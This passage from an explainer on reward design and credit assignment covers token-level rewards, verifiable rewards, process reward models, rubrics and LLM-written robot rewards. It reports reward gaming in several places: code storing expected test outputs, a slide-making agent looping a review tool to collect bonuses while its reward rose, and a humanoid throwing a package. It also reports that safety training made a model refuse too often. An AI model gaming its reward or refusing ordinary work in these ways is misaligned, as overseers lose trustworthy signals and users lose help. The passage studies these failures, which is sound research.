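Real ratings are on a fixed scale, so they wouldn't vary by 30 points. Instead, each token's share of the score shrinks, and the ratio of noise to signal stays the same.

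The calculation is pessimistic because it treats the effects of all the other tokens as noise. Those tokens are known, so a learner that can estimate their effects can subtract them. A value function estimates some of these effects.

### Working out step rewards from totals

A learner can sometimes work out the step rewards from totals alone. Suppose an attempt that visits situation A twice and situation B once scores 5, and an attempt that visits A once and B twice scores 4. Then A must be worth 2 and B 1. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) built learning methods on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. The learner counts how often each combination of state and action occurs in an attempt, sees only the total reward, and looks for the step rewards that best fit all the totals so far.

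They measure the cost of learning by how much less the learner earns than the best policy would have earned, added up over K attempts. With S states, A actions and H steps, and a learner that already knows how its actions change the state, this shortfall grows no faster than

S × A × H × √K

apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per attempt therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. Finding the best choice at each stage of this method is computationally hard. A more practical method, which also learns how actions change the state, has a bound of S² × A^(3/2) × H^(3/2) × √K. Doubling the length of an attempt multiplies that bound by about 2.8.

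These bounds are useful only if there are few enough states for the learner to visit them repeatedly. In text, each distinct sequence of tokens so far is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. The method also needs numerical totals rather than comparisons. Efroni and colleagues add that if good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the basic training rule, which makes everything in a high-scoring attempt more likely, can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H.

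Scoring parts of an attempt separately might seem an obvious improvement. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each attempt into m equal segments and found that the benefit depends on the kind of feedback. When the learner sees the sum of the rewards in each segment, more segments hardly help, because it can already separate the effects of recurring steps. When it sees only a thumbs up or down for each segment, more segments help enormously. The bound on the shortfall then contains the factor

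exp(H × r / 2m)

where r is the largest reward possible for one step. With 48 steps and r = 0.5, this factor is about 163,000 for one segment, 20 for four segments and 2.7 for twelve.

The chance of a thumbs up follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model. If most attempts have high total rewards, nearly all of them get a thumbs up, and the ratings no longer show which attempts are better. Shorter segments keep the totals in the range where ratings vary. This is another reason to use short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, although comparisons have less of this problem when the two clips are similar in quality.

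### From comparisons to scores

A comparison carries less information than a numerical total, but *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that a learner can convert comparisons into approximate scores. The learner keeps all the reward functions that still fit people's answers. If these functions give a new attempt roughly the same score, the learner uses that score without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the new attempt several times with one fixed attempt. If they prefer the new one 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts it about 1 point higher, because ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

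With this conversion, the learner needs no more practice attempts than it would with numerical rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward function is and doesn't grow with the number of attempts.

When people compare complete attempts, the theorem's conversion produces one score per attempt, so the underlying method must already be able to learn from such scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that judging whole outputs is as good as judging steps. The designer also has to know the curve that connects differences in reward to people's choices. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify without that curve. The same can happen if people never make mistakes, because their choices then don't show how large the differences in reward are.

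Even when the curve is known, the bound on the number of comparisons grows with 1/α², where α is the curve's smallest slope. For the Bradley-Terry curve, 1/α² is about 26 if totals can differ by at most 1, and about 485 million if they can differ by up to 10.

### Is step-by-step feedback fundamentally better?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. They considered a learner with a fixed set of n attempts, each with a total score. It fits a step-reward function to the totals, then trains on the fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them. For any policy, the error in the predicted return is at most on the order of

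H^(3/2) × √(C × L / n)

Here L grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. If the new policy takes some action in some state five times as often as the policy that produced the data, C is at least 5.

A learner with step rewards also needs more data in proportion to C, so having only totals multiplies the data needed by a power of H. Jia and colleagues conclude that any large gap seen in practice probably comes from the training methods. But a power of H can still mean much more data. When attempts become twice as long, n has to be eight times as large to keep this bound the same.

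The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards could cancel in the totals. Suppose every attempt passes through the same middle state, with two ways in and two ways out. If the errors are +1 and −1 on the ways in, and −1 and +1 on the ways out, they cancel when an attempt takes the first way in and the first way out, or the second way in and the second way out. But the data would also include the other two combinations, where the errors add up to +2 and −2, so the fit would be visibly wrong.

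This argument depends on different paths meeting in the same state, which never happens in text because the state contains every token so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for a language model choosing one token at a time, C is essentially the ratio of the probabilities of complete texts. If training makes every token in a 48-token summary 10% more likely, the ratio is 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97. For 500 tokens, it is about 5 × 10²⁰. The drift penalty limits this ratio. A reward model may also judge unfamiliar text well because it has learned general features of language, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

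Learners that collect their own data can need far more attempts when they see only the total reward. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give a method that learns from totals in a number of attempts proportional to the cube of the number of steps, given suitable assumptions about coverage and the functions it fits. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of the number of features. They show too that fitting a reward model first and exploring separately afterwards can trap a learner where it gathers no useful data.

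### Dividing a final score among the words

For language models, then, the case for finer credit rests mainly on experiments. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, used the reward model itself to divide its score. It scores the text after every token, and each token receives the change:

reward for token t = score(first t tokens) − score(first t − 1 tokens)

In their example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse, and its answer scores 0.8. The table uses a shorter answer and invented intermediate scores, and treats each word as one token.

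| Text so far | Score | Reward for the newest word |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10 | |
| Yes | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| Yes, Disney | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Yes, Disney created | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Yes, Disney created him | 0.80 | +0.20 |

The rewards add up to 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. This is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change which answer is best. It works like the per-word BLEU reward for translation, but uses a learned score as the potential.

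Li and colleagues tested the method on question answering with a 7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's answers won 59.5% of comparisons with the starting model's and lost 20.5%. Training with one final reward instead gave 37.5% wins and 38.0% losses. The improvement is large, but the baseline was weak, since ordinary training had produced no gain by this measure. A value function should also learn to predict each token's effect, so redistribution would have less to add when ordinary training works well.

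### Scores for unfinished text

Redistribution relies on scores for unfinished answers, but a reward model trained only on complete texts scores unfinished ones unreliably. Its training determines how complete answers should rank, not what score each unfinished answer should get. Two reward models could agree on every complete answer while one scores the unfinished answer "Yes" at 0.6 and the other at −3. With the second model, redistribution would give "Yes" a reward of −3.1 and the later words a total of 3.8.

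It's unclear whether the score of an unfinished text should rate it as a beginning or as a complete answer. "The trial did not" is a promising start to a true sentence, but it is a poor answer if the model stops there. One remedy is to train the reward model on unfinished texts too.

In redistribution, errors in the intermediate scores cancel in the total, so they make learning noisier without changing the best policy. Some systems instead use these scores to choose tokens while a model is writing, without training it further. Errors are more serious there, because a low score can make the system abandon a good beginning before later words can offset it.

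### Learning rewards for tokens and phrases

Another approach is to train a new reward model whose token rewards explain people's choices between complete texts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, gave each token a reward between 0 and 1. They found that adding these rewards up, as Christiano and colleagues did for robot clips, tends to rank longer texts higher. For example, ten mediocre tokens worth 0.5 each total 5, while five good ones worth 0.8 each total only 4. Averaging the rewards removes this bias, and a smooth version of the maximum suits tasks where one token matters most.

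In a 2025 update, Yang and colleagues report results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model scored 49.3 with token rewards and 36.6 with a single reward. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, the scores were much closer, at 7.93 and 7.76. A second starting model also gained more on Arena-Hard (18.7 to 26.0) than on MT-Bench (7.11 to 7.13).

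A token may still be too small a unit to reward. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit" and "cod", whose contribution depends on what follows. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards short segments. A new segment starts wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain. After "Mickey", for example, a model gives "Mouse" a probability close to 1, so the two words stay together.

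The reward model learns to score each segment of a text so that the average score predicts which answer people chose. During reinforcement learning, the program splits each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 0.6 for a three-token segment gives each token 0.2. Yin and colleagues report better results with this method than with either one reward for the whole text or a separate reward for each token.

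Their method fits the average of the segment rewards but trains the language model to maximize the sum, which could bring back the incentive to write more. They first subtract the typical reward for a segment's position in the text, so an average segment adds roughly nothing to the sum, but adding an above-average one would still increase it.

### Is the gain from finer credit or a better reward?

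Token rewards from a new reward model can help either because the new model judges texts better or because it places the credit better. Zhou, Ji and colleagues tested this in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*. They trained a model to turn rejected answers into preferred ones and to leave preferred answers unchanged. Tokens in a new answer earn +1 until the rewritten version first differs. After that, a token earns −1 if the rewriting model would have chosen a different one at that point, and 0 otherwise.

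If the model rewrites "the trial did not fail" as "the trial did not succeed", the first four words earn +1 each and "fail" earns −1. Zhou and colleagues also trained language models with the sum of these scores, here +3, as a single final reward. This kept the new way of judging texts but no longer gave each word its own reward. The table gives their results for a model with 2 billion parameters. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness.

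| Training | Dialogue summaries: win rate | Safety: win rate | Safety: helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.45 |
| Ordinary reward model, one score | 0.61 | 0.59 | −9.57 |
| Rewriting model, token scores added into one | 0.80 | 0.71 | −9.16 |
| Rewriting model, separate token scores | 0.83 | 0.88 | −4.14 |

Most of the gain on summaries remained without the finer credit, but separate token scores made a large difference for safety, especially to helpfulness. The ordinary method had taught the model to refuse too often, perhaps because one low score for an unsafe answer doesn't show which part to change. The gains that Yang and colleagues report could likewise come partly from a better reward model. Redistribution tests finer credit more cleanly because it keeps the same reward model.

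### Can credit be too fine?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing credit very finely can make training unstable, because a noisy judgement of a whole answer gives little reliable information about single tokens. Their method first divides credit among sentences. It deletes single words from each sentence, measures how the reward model's score for the whole answer changes, and uses a bargaining formula to give each sentence a share. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The reward model scores whole answers with a word missing, so it doesn't have to score half-written ones.

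The weights change only the size of each token's credit, never its sign:

token's credit = answer's credit × [(1 − λ) + λ × relative weight]

Here λ controls how much the weights matter, and the program limits extreme weights. Suppose an answer has a credit of +1 and λ is 0.5. A wrong name with a relative weight of 0.2 still gets a credit of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.6, so training makes it more likely, though less strongly than the rest of the answer. Redistributing the reward according to changes in score could instead give the name a negative reward.

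GPT-4o-mini rated the method's answers better than those from ordinary training in 53.0% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%. With the same judge, the full method beat a version with only sentence-level credit by a wider margin (54.5% to 35.4%) than it beat a version with only token-level credit (48.6% to 41.6%), so sentence-level credit alone doesn't seem to have improved the final answers much. The main evidence for sentence-level credit is that token-only credit was more likely to become unstable early in training in stress tests with more aggressive settings.

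### Token rewards from a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model, but the language model it produces contains a reward for every token. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt

The logarithm splits into one term per token, β log[π(token) / π₀(token)], and a designer can use each term as that token's reward when training another model.

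Suppose the original model has written "the trial did not" and gives "succeed" a probability of 0.75 and "fail" 0.25. The sentence ending in "succeed" is true and gets a reward of 1, the one ending in "fail" is false and gets 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the two words probabilities of 0.891 and 0.109. Their token rewards are ln(0.891/0.75) = +0.17 and ln(0.109/0.25) = −0.83. These differ by exactly 1, as the sentence rewards do, and the negative reward falls on "fail", the word that makes the sentence false.

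A real model trained on limited comparisons only approximates this policy. The comparisons also may not determine how to divide a text's total reward among its tokens, as with rewards for clips.

The signal may also be weak in low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory by training only a small add-on to a model. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that the add-on keeps token probabilities close to the originals, so the log ratios between the two are all near zero. Using the sizes of these ratios to divide a fixed amount of credit may spread it almost evenly or give most of it to a few arbitrary tokens. ARCA instead measures how much the add-on changes the network's internal state at each token. In a small test on math problems, it avoided both extremes and performed about as well as the alternatives.

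### Using another model's probabilities

Work in 2025 and 2026 also used *on-policy distillation*, in which a stronger model, the teacher, supplies a signal for every token the student writes. The student's reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives "fail" a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.25), or −1.61. Unlike ordinary imitation, this method trains the student on text it wrote itself, including what to do after its own mistakes. In *self-distillation*, the teacher can be the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct answer or a criticism of the student's first attempt.

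This reward is dense, but it measures how closely the student matches the teacher. The highest average reward a student can earn is zero, which it gets by giving every token the same probability as the teacher does. Like likelihood training, the reward can penalize a harmless synonym as heavily as a falsehood. The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable after unusual beginnings that the teacher would never have written.

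Distillation comes closest to specifying a reward for each word, because it gives every token an exact value without anyone having to write a formula for good text. But it requires a teacher worth copying, or extra information that makes the same model a better teacher. Redistribution and sentence-level credit only estimate which parts of a text contributed to its overall score. If a reward model favours copied sentences, as the early summarizer's did, finer credit may teach the learner to copy sooner.

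## When the result or the steps can be checked, are preferences still needed?

A summarizer can learn to copy sentences because its labelers prefer copied ones. Using a program to compare a number with the known answer avoids this kind of labeler bias.

The argument for preferences starts from the lack of a good dense reward, but that alone doesn't make preferences necessary. A program can instantly check whether a solution's final answer is 14, or whether a piece of software passes its tests, even though nobody can say what the solution's ninth word is worth. The check gives the designer an exact reward for the whole output, so nobody has to compare outputs. The stacking arm's plain reward and the check on the cabinet door both worked this way.

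When a language model's answers can be checked, researchers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as keeping the objective of RLHF but replacing the reward model with a fixed test. A correct answer gets a positive reward and a wrong one gets 0.

### Training on the final answer

The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with rewards from two rules. The accuracy rule rewarded correct results. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could find and check it. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared tests. The format rule rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning between two markers. The two rewards had equal weight,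 and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt's credit depended on how it compared with the rest:

credit = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four have the right answer. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This method still compares whole outputs, but a program scores them, and the group's average takes the place of a value function.

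On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total, and some attempts were tens of thousands of tokens long. Spreading credit evenly across an output should work worst when the output is that long. Coarse feedback can evidently still work when it is accurate and the learner can make millions of attempts.

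The model also has to succeed sometimes at the start. DeepSeek's smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on the competition problems and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same kind of training worked on a 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in mathematics, so size wasn't the only factor. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its standard version.

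The two rules also didn't cover readability or general requests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model rather than by people. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

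Checkers make mistakes too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that filtered mathematical solutions with a small GPT model instead of fixed rules, and the share it kept rose from 25% to 73%. The rules had probably rejected many correct answers in an unexpected form, though the GPT model may also have accepted some wrong ones.

A checker's random mistakes do limited harm. If a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0 misjudges one answer in ten at random, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours right answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If a program can pass its three tests by storing the three expected outputs, training will reinforce that trick every time the model tries it.

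### Rewarding the lines of working

A check on the final answer can't locate a mistake, and it accepts a right answer that came from bad reasoning. A *process reward* scores each step of a solution, which here usually means a line of working, not a single token. DeepSeek tried process reward models, networks trained to give such scores, and abandoned them for three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
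- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps.
- The model in training learns to exploit the model that scores its steps. Retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers. It cautioned that its own failure didn't rule out the approach.

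Two earlier studies had given reasons for optimism. In one of them, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on school mathematics. Annotators compared 1,560 of the model's solutions with a reference and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer had a mistake in its working. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and they selected one.

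| How the model learned | How they selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
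| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding only right answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, but the working was flawed much more often. The figures for flawed working are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either rater did.

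The table also shows that step labels added little to a reward model trained on final answers. Although that model was trained only on whether solutions ended correctly, its predictions after each line agreed better with the human step labels than with the final results. Perhaps recognizing correct steps is easier than predicting which faulty solutions will reach the right answer by luck. Similarly, a reward model trained on comparisons of whole summaries learned to detect single wrong words. Uesato and colleagues warn that the agreement with step labels may be specific to their set of problems.

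*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Labelers at OpenAI marked steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, giving 800,000 labels in total. At ten seconds a label, that would take about 2,200 hours, over a year of full-time work for one person. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers, because each contained a mistake the model had missed.

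The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each line is correct. Ten lines at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one line's probability drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

From a large pool of solutions, the reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer from 100 solutions 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers was right 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

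The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they trained small reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of feedback. The large process reward model provided this feedback in place of the labelers. The models trained on step feedback did better at every amount of data. In the same setup, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

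Lightman and colleagues also point out that when the final answer is hard to check, a person deciding whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway. Marking that mistake takes little extra work and gives the learner more information than a verdict alone, which weakens the case for judging whole outputs.

These results don't contradict DeepSeek's experience, because Lightman and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model that chooses among existing solutions can be misled only by mistakes those solutions already contain. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the solutions is trained on the scores, so it can learn to write flawed solutions that score well. DeepSeek's experience also fits the theory from Jia and colleagues, in which step feedback has no overwhelming statistical advantage.

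### From algebra to actions

Later work has mostly tried to use both step scores and final-answer checks. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies in which process reward models beat outcome reward models at mathematics, but notes that judging steps is more complex. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final-answer checks as reliable but sparse, while learned step scores give more frequent feedback but can be biased or exploited. It therefore adds step scores to training and uses the final-answer check to control them.

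Combining rewards for the steps and the final answer requires another choice of weights. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) rewards a small model for the share of its steps that match a written solution, and separately for the right answer. It tests weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on the steps. The choice of weight can determine whether a solution that matches four steps out of five but ends with the wrong answer scores higher than one that finds the right answer by its own method and matches only one step.

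| Weight on steps | Four matching steps, wrong answer | One matching step, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With the highest weight, the model gets a higher reward for following the textbook and reaching a wrong answer than for solving the problem in a new way.

Steps are harder to judge for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by searching, editing files or using other tools. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but opening a file may be useful, harmless or a waste of time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that designers have to estimate the value of an action like this from how the task turns out. They could, for example, run the agent ten times from just before the action and ten times from just after it. If it succeeds four times in the first set and seven in the second, the action is worth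 about +0.3. This takes many runs, and the estimate applies only to that agent, since another might make better use of the file.

The same paper proposes checking steps with a program instead. If a step should return a list of dates, the program can confirm that it did. Such checks need no human labels, and there is no learned judge to exploit. But a correctly formatted list can still contain the wrong dates.

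Other designers ask a model to judge the steps. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical search agent this way. The judge scores each search or answer against the criteria that apply at that point, and training compares that score with the scores of other steps taken in similar situations. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a judge with written criteria to help choose training data for software agents, because tests alone miss bad habits. The resulting agents did better on new tasks, but people still had to write most of the criteria.

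### Slides, and a reward for every turn

Another way to reward each step is to measure how much it improves the unfinished work. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research a topic and build a set of slides, using 14 tools over 20 to 35 turns. The reward for each turn was

quality after the action − quality before it + a small bonus

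Each action's reward included the change in the slides' quality. The model also received a bonus of 0.01 for an action that ran successfully and 0.1 for finishing the presentation, with a penalty of 0.02 for a failed action. If a new slide raises the quality from 0.50 to 0.56, the model earns 0.06 for the improvement and 0.01 for the successful action, or 0.07 in total. The changes in quality add up to the quality of the finished slides.

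This gives each turn a clear reward, but only if a program can measure the quality of half-finished slides. The quality score is a weighted average of six parts:

- titles, sections and word counts
- whether the slides display properly
- a rating of each slide's code by the model Claude Opus 4.6
- a rating of each slide's appearance by the same model
- content, including mentions of the topic and overlap with the research results
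- how well a model can guess the original instructions from the slides, which depends largely on shared words

Designing this score raises the same difficulty as specifying a reward. Someone had to decide to give content twice the weight of titles and word counts. The appearance ratings are subjective and come from a single model, and word overlap indicates truth no better here than it did in ROUGE.

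After 200 updates, the average quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.72, and the model finished 46 of 48 presentations, up from 34. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. The evaluation used the same quality score as the training, so it doesn't show whether people would have liked the slides better.

With further training, the model stopped making slides. After 1,000 updates, it spent all 35 turns calling a tool that reviews them. The tool always ran successfully, so the model collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 points. Slides with a quality of 0.72 would have earned at least twice as much, but trying to make them risked failed actions and penalties. The simulated cars that stood still to avoid collisions had a similar problem. The average training reward kept rising as the model got worse, from about −0.6 just after update 200 to about −0.1, so a designer watching only that number would have thought the model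 was improving.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their reward as potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee covers the rewards for changes in quality but not the bonus, which doesn't cancel when the model repeats an action. They blame the collapse on the bonus, the lack of a drift penalty, and their use of only two attempts per group. With two attempts, DeepSeek's formula gives credits of +1 and −1 however small the difference in reward, so a reward difference of 0.01 counted as much as a good new slide.

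### Rubrics for writing that nobody can check

Many writing tasks have no checker. *DeepSeek-R1* gives open-ended questions and creative writing as examples. Summaries are another example, and recent papers add emotional support, research plans and long research reports. A model can compare a short answer with a reference, but this works less well for long pieces, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion.

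For these tasks, designers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a model scores one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which each score s has a weight w:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Suppose a rubric for summarizing the failed medical trial gives 5 points for reporting the failure, 3 for adding no unsupported claims about side effects, and 2 for staying under 48 tokens. A short summary that wrongly reports a success gets 5 out of 10, while an accurate but long one gets 8. If the designer instead gives 2 points for reporting the failure and 5 for staying under the limit, the false summary gets 8 and the accurate one gets 5.

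Unlike a preference, a rubric shows why one summary scored higher than another. It is also easier to write than a formula, because the judge can apply a criterion such as "reports the failure" without a definition in code. But the designer has to choose the criteria and their weights, as with rewards for walking robots. People who compare two summaries can weigh accuracy against length without putting numbers on either.

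Designers often use preferences to build the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and rewards both when the judge picks the preferred answer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five rubrics for each pair of outputs and checks whether they support the original choice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a rubric for scoring the preferred reply above the other one. These rubrics turn preferences into explicit criteria, so they still depend on the quality of the original choices.

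Scoring with a rubric can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run with expert-written criteria cost about $12 in judge fees. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined with more training.

A higher score doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured answers' coverage and appropriateness separately. With a fairly strong drift penalty, its method, designed to resist exploitation, raised coverage from 26.6 to 28.4, while appropriateness barely changed, going from 54.1 to 53.6. Ordinary rubric training scored 4.3 points lower than this method, and the gap grew to 11–20 points when the penalty was weaker.

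More precise criteria don't necessarily help. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rubrics full of specific numerical thresholds narrowed the reward and carried over less well to other tasks. For example, a requirement to cite at least five sources is easy to check, but meeting it is weak evidence that the sources are good. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria with checkable values from those that need judgement. It also trains the judge, before using it, to match the median scores of several stronger models.

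### What DeepSeek does now

DeepSeek has changed its practice since DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation. Instead, the model in training uses rubrics to judge attempts itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing.

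DeepSeek reports that this works better than the old approach and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The company trains specialist models in separate fields with reinforcement learning, then uses on-policy distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier models.

One company's report can't show what the whole industry does. Even where a program can check the answer, developers may care about more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* mentions style, consistency and length, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi. DeepSeek uses different length penalties to train some models to reason briefly and others at length.

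If one model is both writer and judge, it can make a false claim, fail to detect the error, and give its own output full marks for accuracy. The remaining human annotations protect against this only if they happen to cover that kind of mistake.

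## Can models now supply the per-step reward for robots?

A language model can judge an essay by reading the whole text, but to judge a robot's movements, a model needs either exact measurements from a simulator or camera footage. A language model can write a program that computes the reward from those measurements. A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, can instead use the footage to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.

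### A language model writes the reward

People mostly design robot rewards by trial and error. Eureka, a 2023 system, automated this process. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Eureka works. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a separate policy on each candidate and keeps the best. The language model then receives training statistics, such as the average, lowest and highest value of each reward term, and uses them to write the next candidates.

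On standard tasks, such rewards matched or beat those written by experts. But the statistics don't show what the robot did. When a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target, Eureka's reward taught it to throw the package instead, and the problem didn't show up in the statistics because the package still arrived.

The Reward Design Agent, developed at Meta, adds a visual check. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package). After each round of training, it scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, based on images from three attempts by each policy. It also writes explanations of the scores and uses them to revise the reward.

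In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 reported that the hands made only weak contact, and it multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact score of the weaker hand. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0, the robot gets no reward for pushing the package forward. A formula still computes the reward at each step, but GPT-5 found the fault by looking at whole attempts, much as people do when they compare clips.

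### Sixteen tasks in a simulator

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and rolling a ball, and four humanoid tasks. The simulator checked whether each attempt succeeded, and another model, GPT-4.1, used videos to rate how well the behaviour followed the instruction. The table gives both results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
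|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (1 for success) | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Dense, written by experts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for the experts' humanoid rewards (0.08 and 0.25), but they mostly failed either way.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

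- **Plugging in a charger.** The charger has to end up within 5 millimetres of the right position and about 11 degrees of the right angle. Only the Reward Design Agent solved this task.
- **Delivering the package.** The agent's policy reached full success early in the search, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Further revisions raised this to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the experts' reward. The project page, *RDA*, lists the agent as the only method to solve this task, presumably because it doesn't count throwing the package as a solution.
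- **A basketball layup.** The reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it, and revisions didn't fix this.

If the agent always delivered the package, its success on the other three humanoid tasks averaged only about 0.23.

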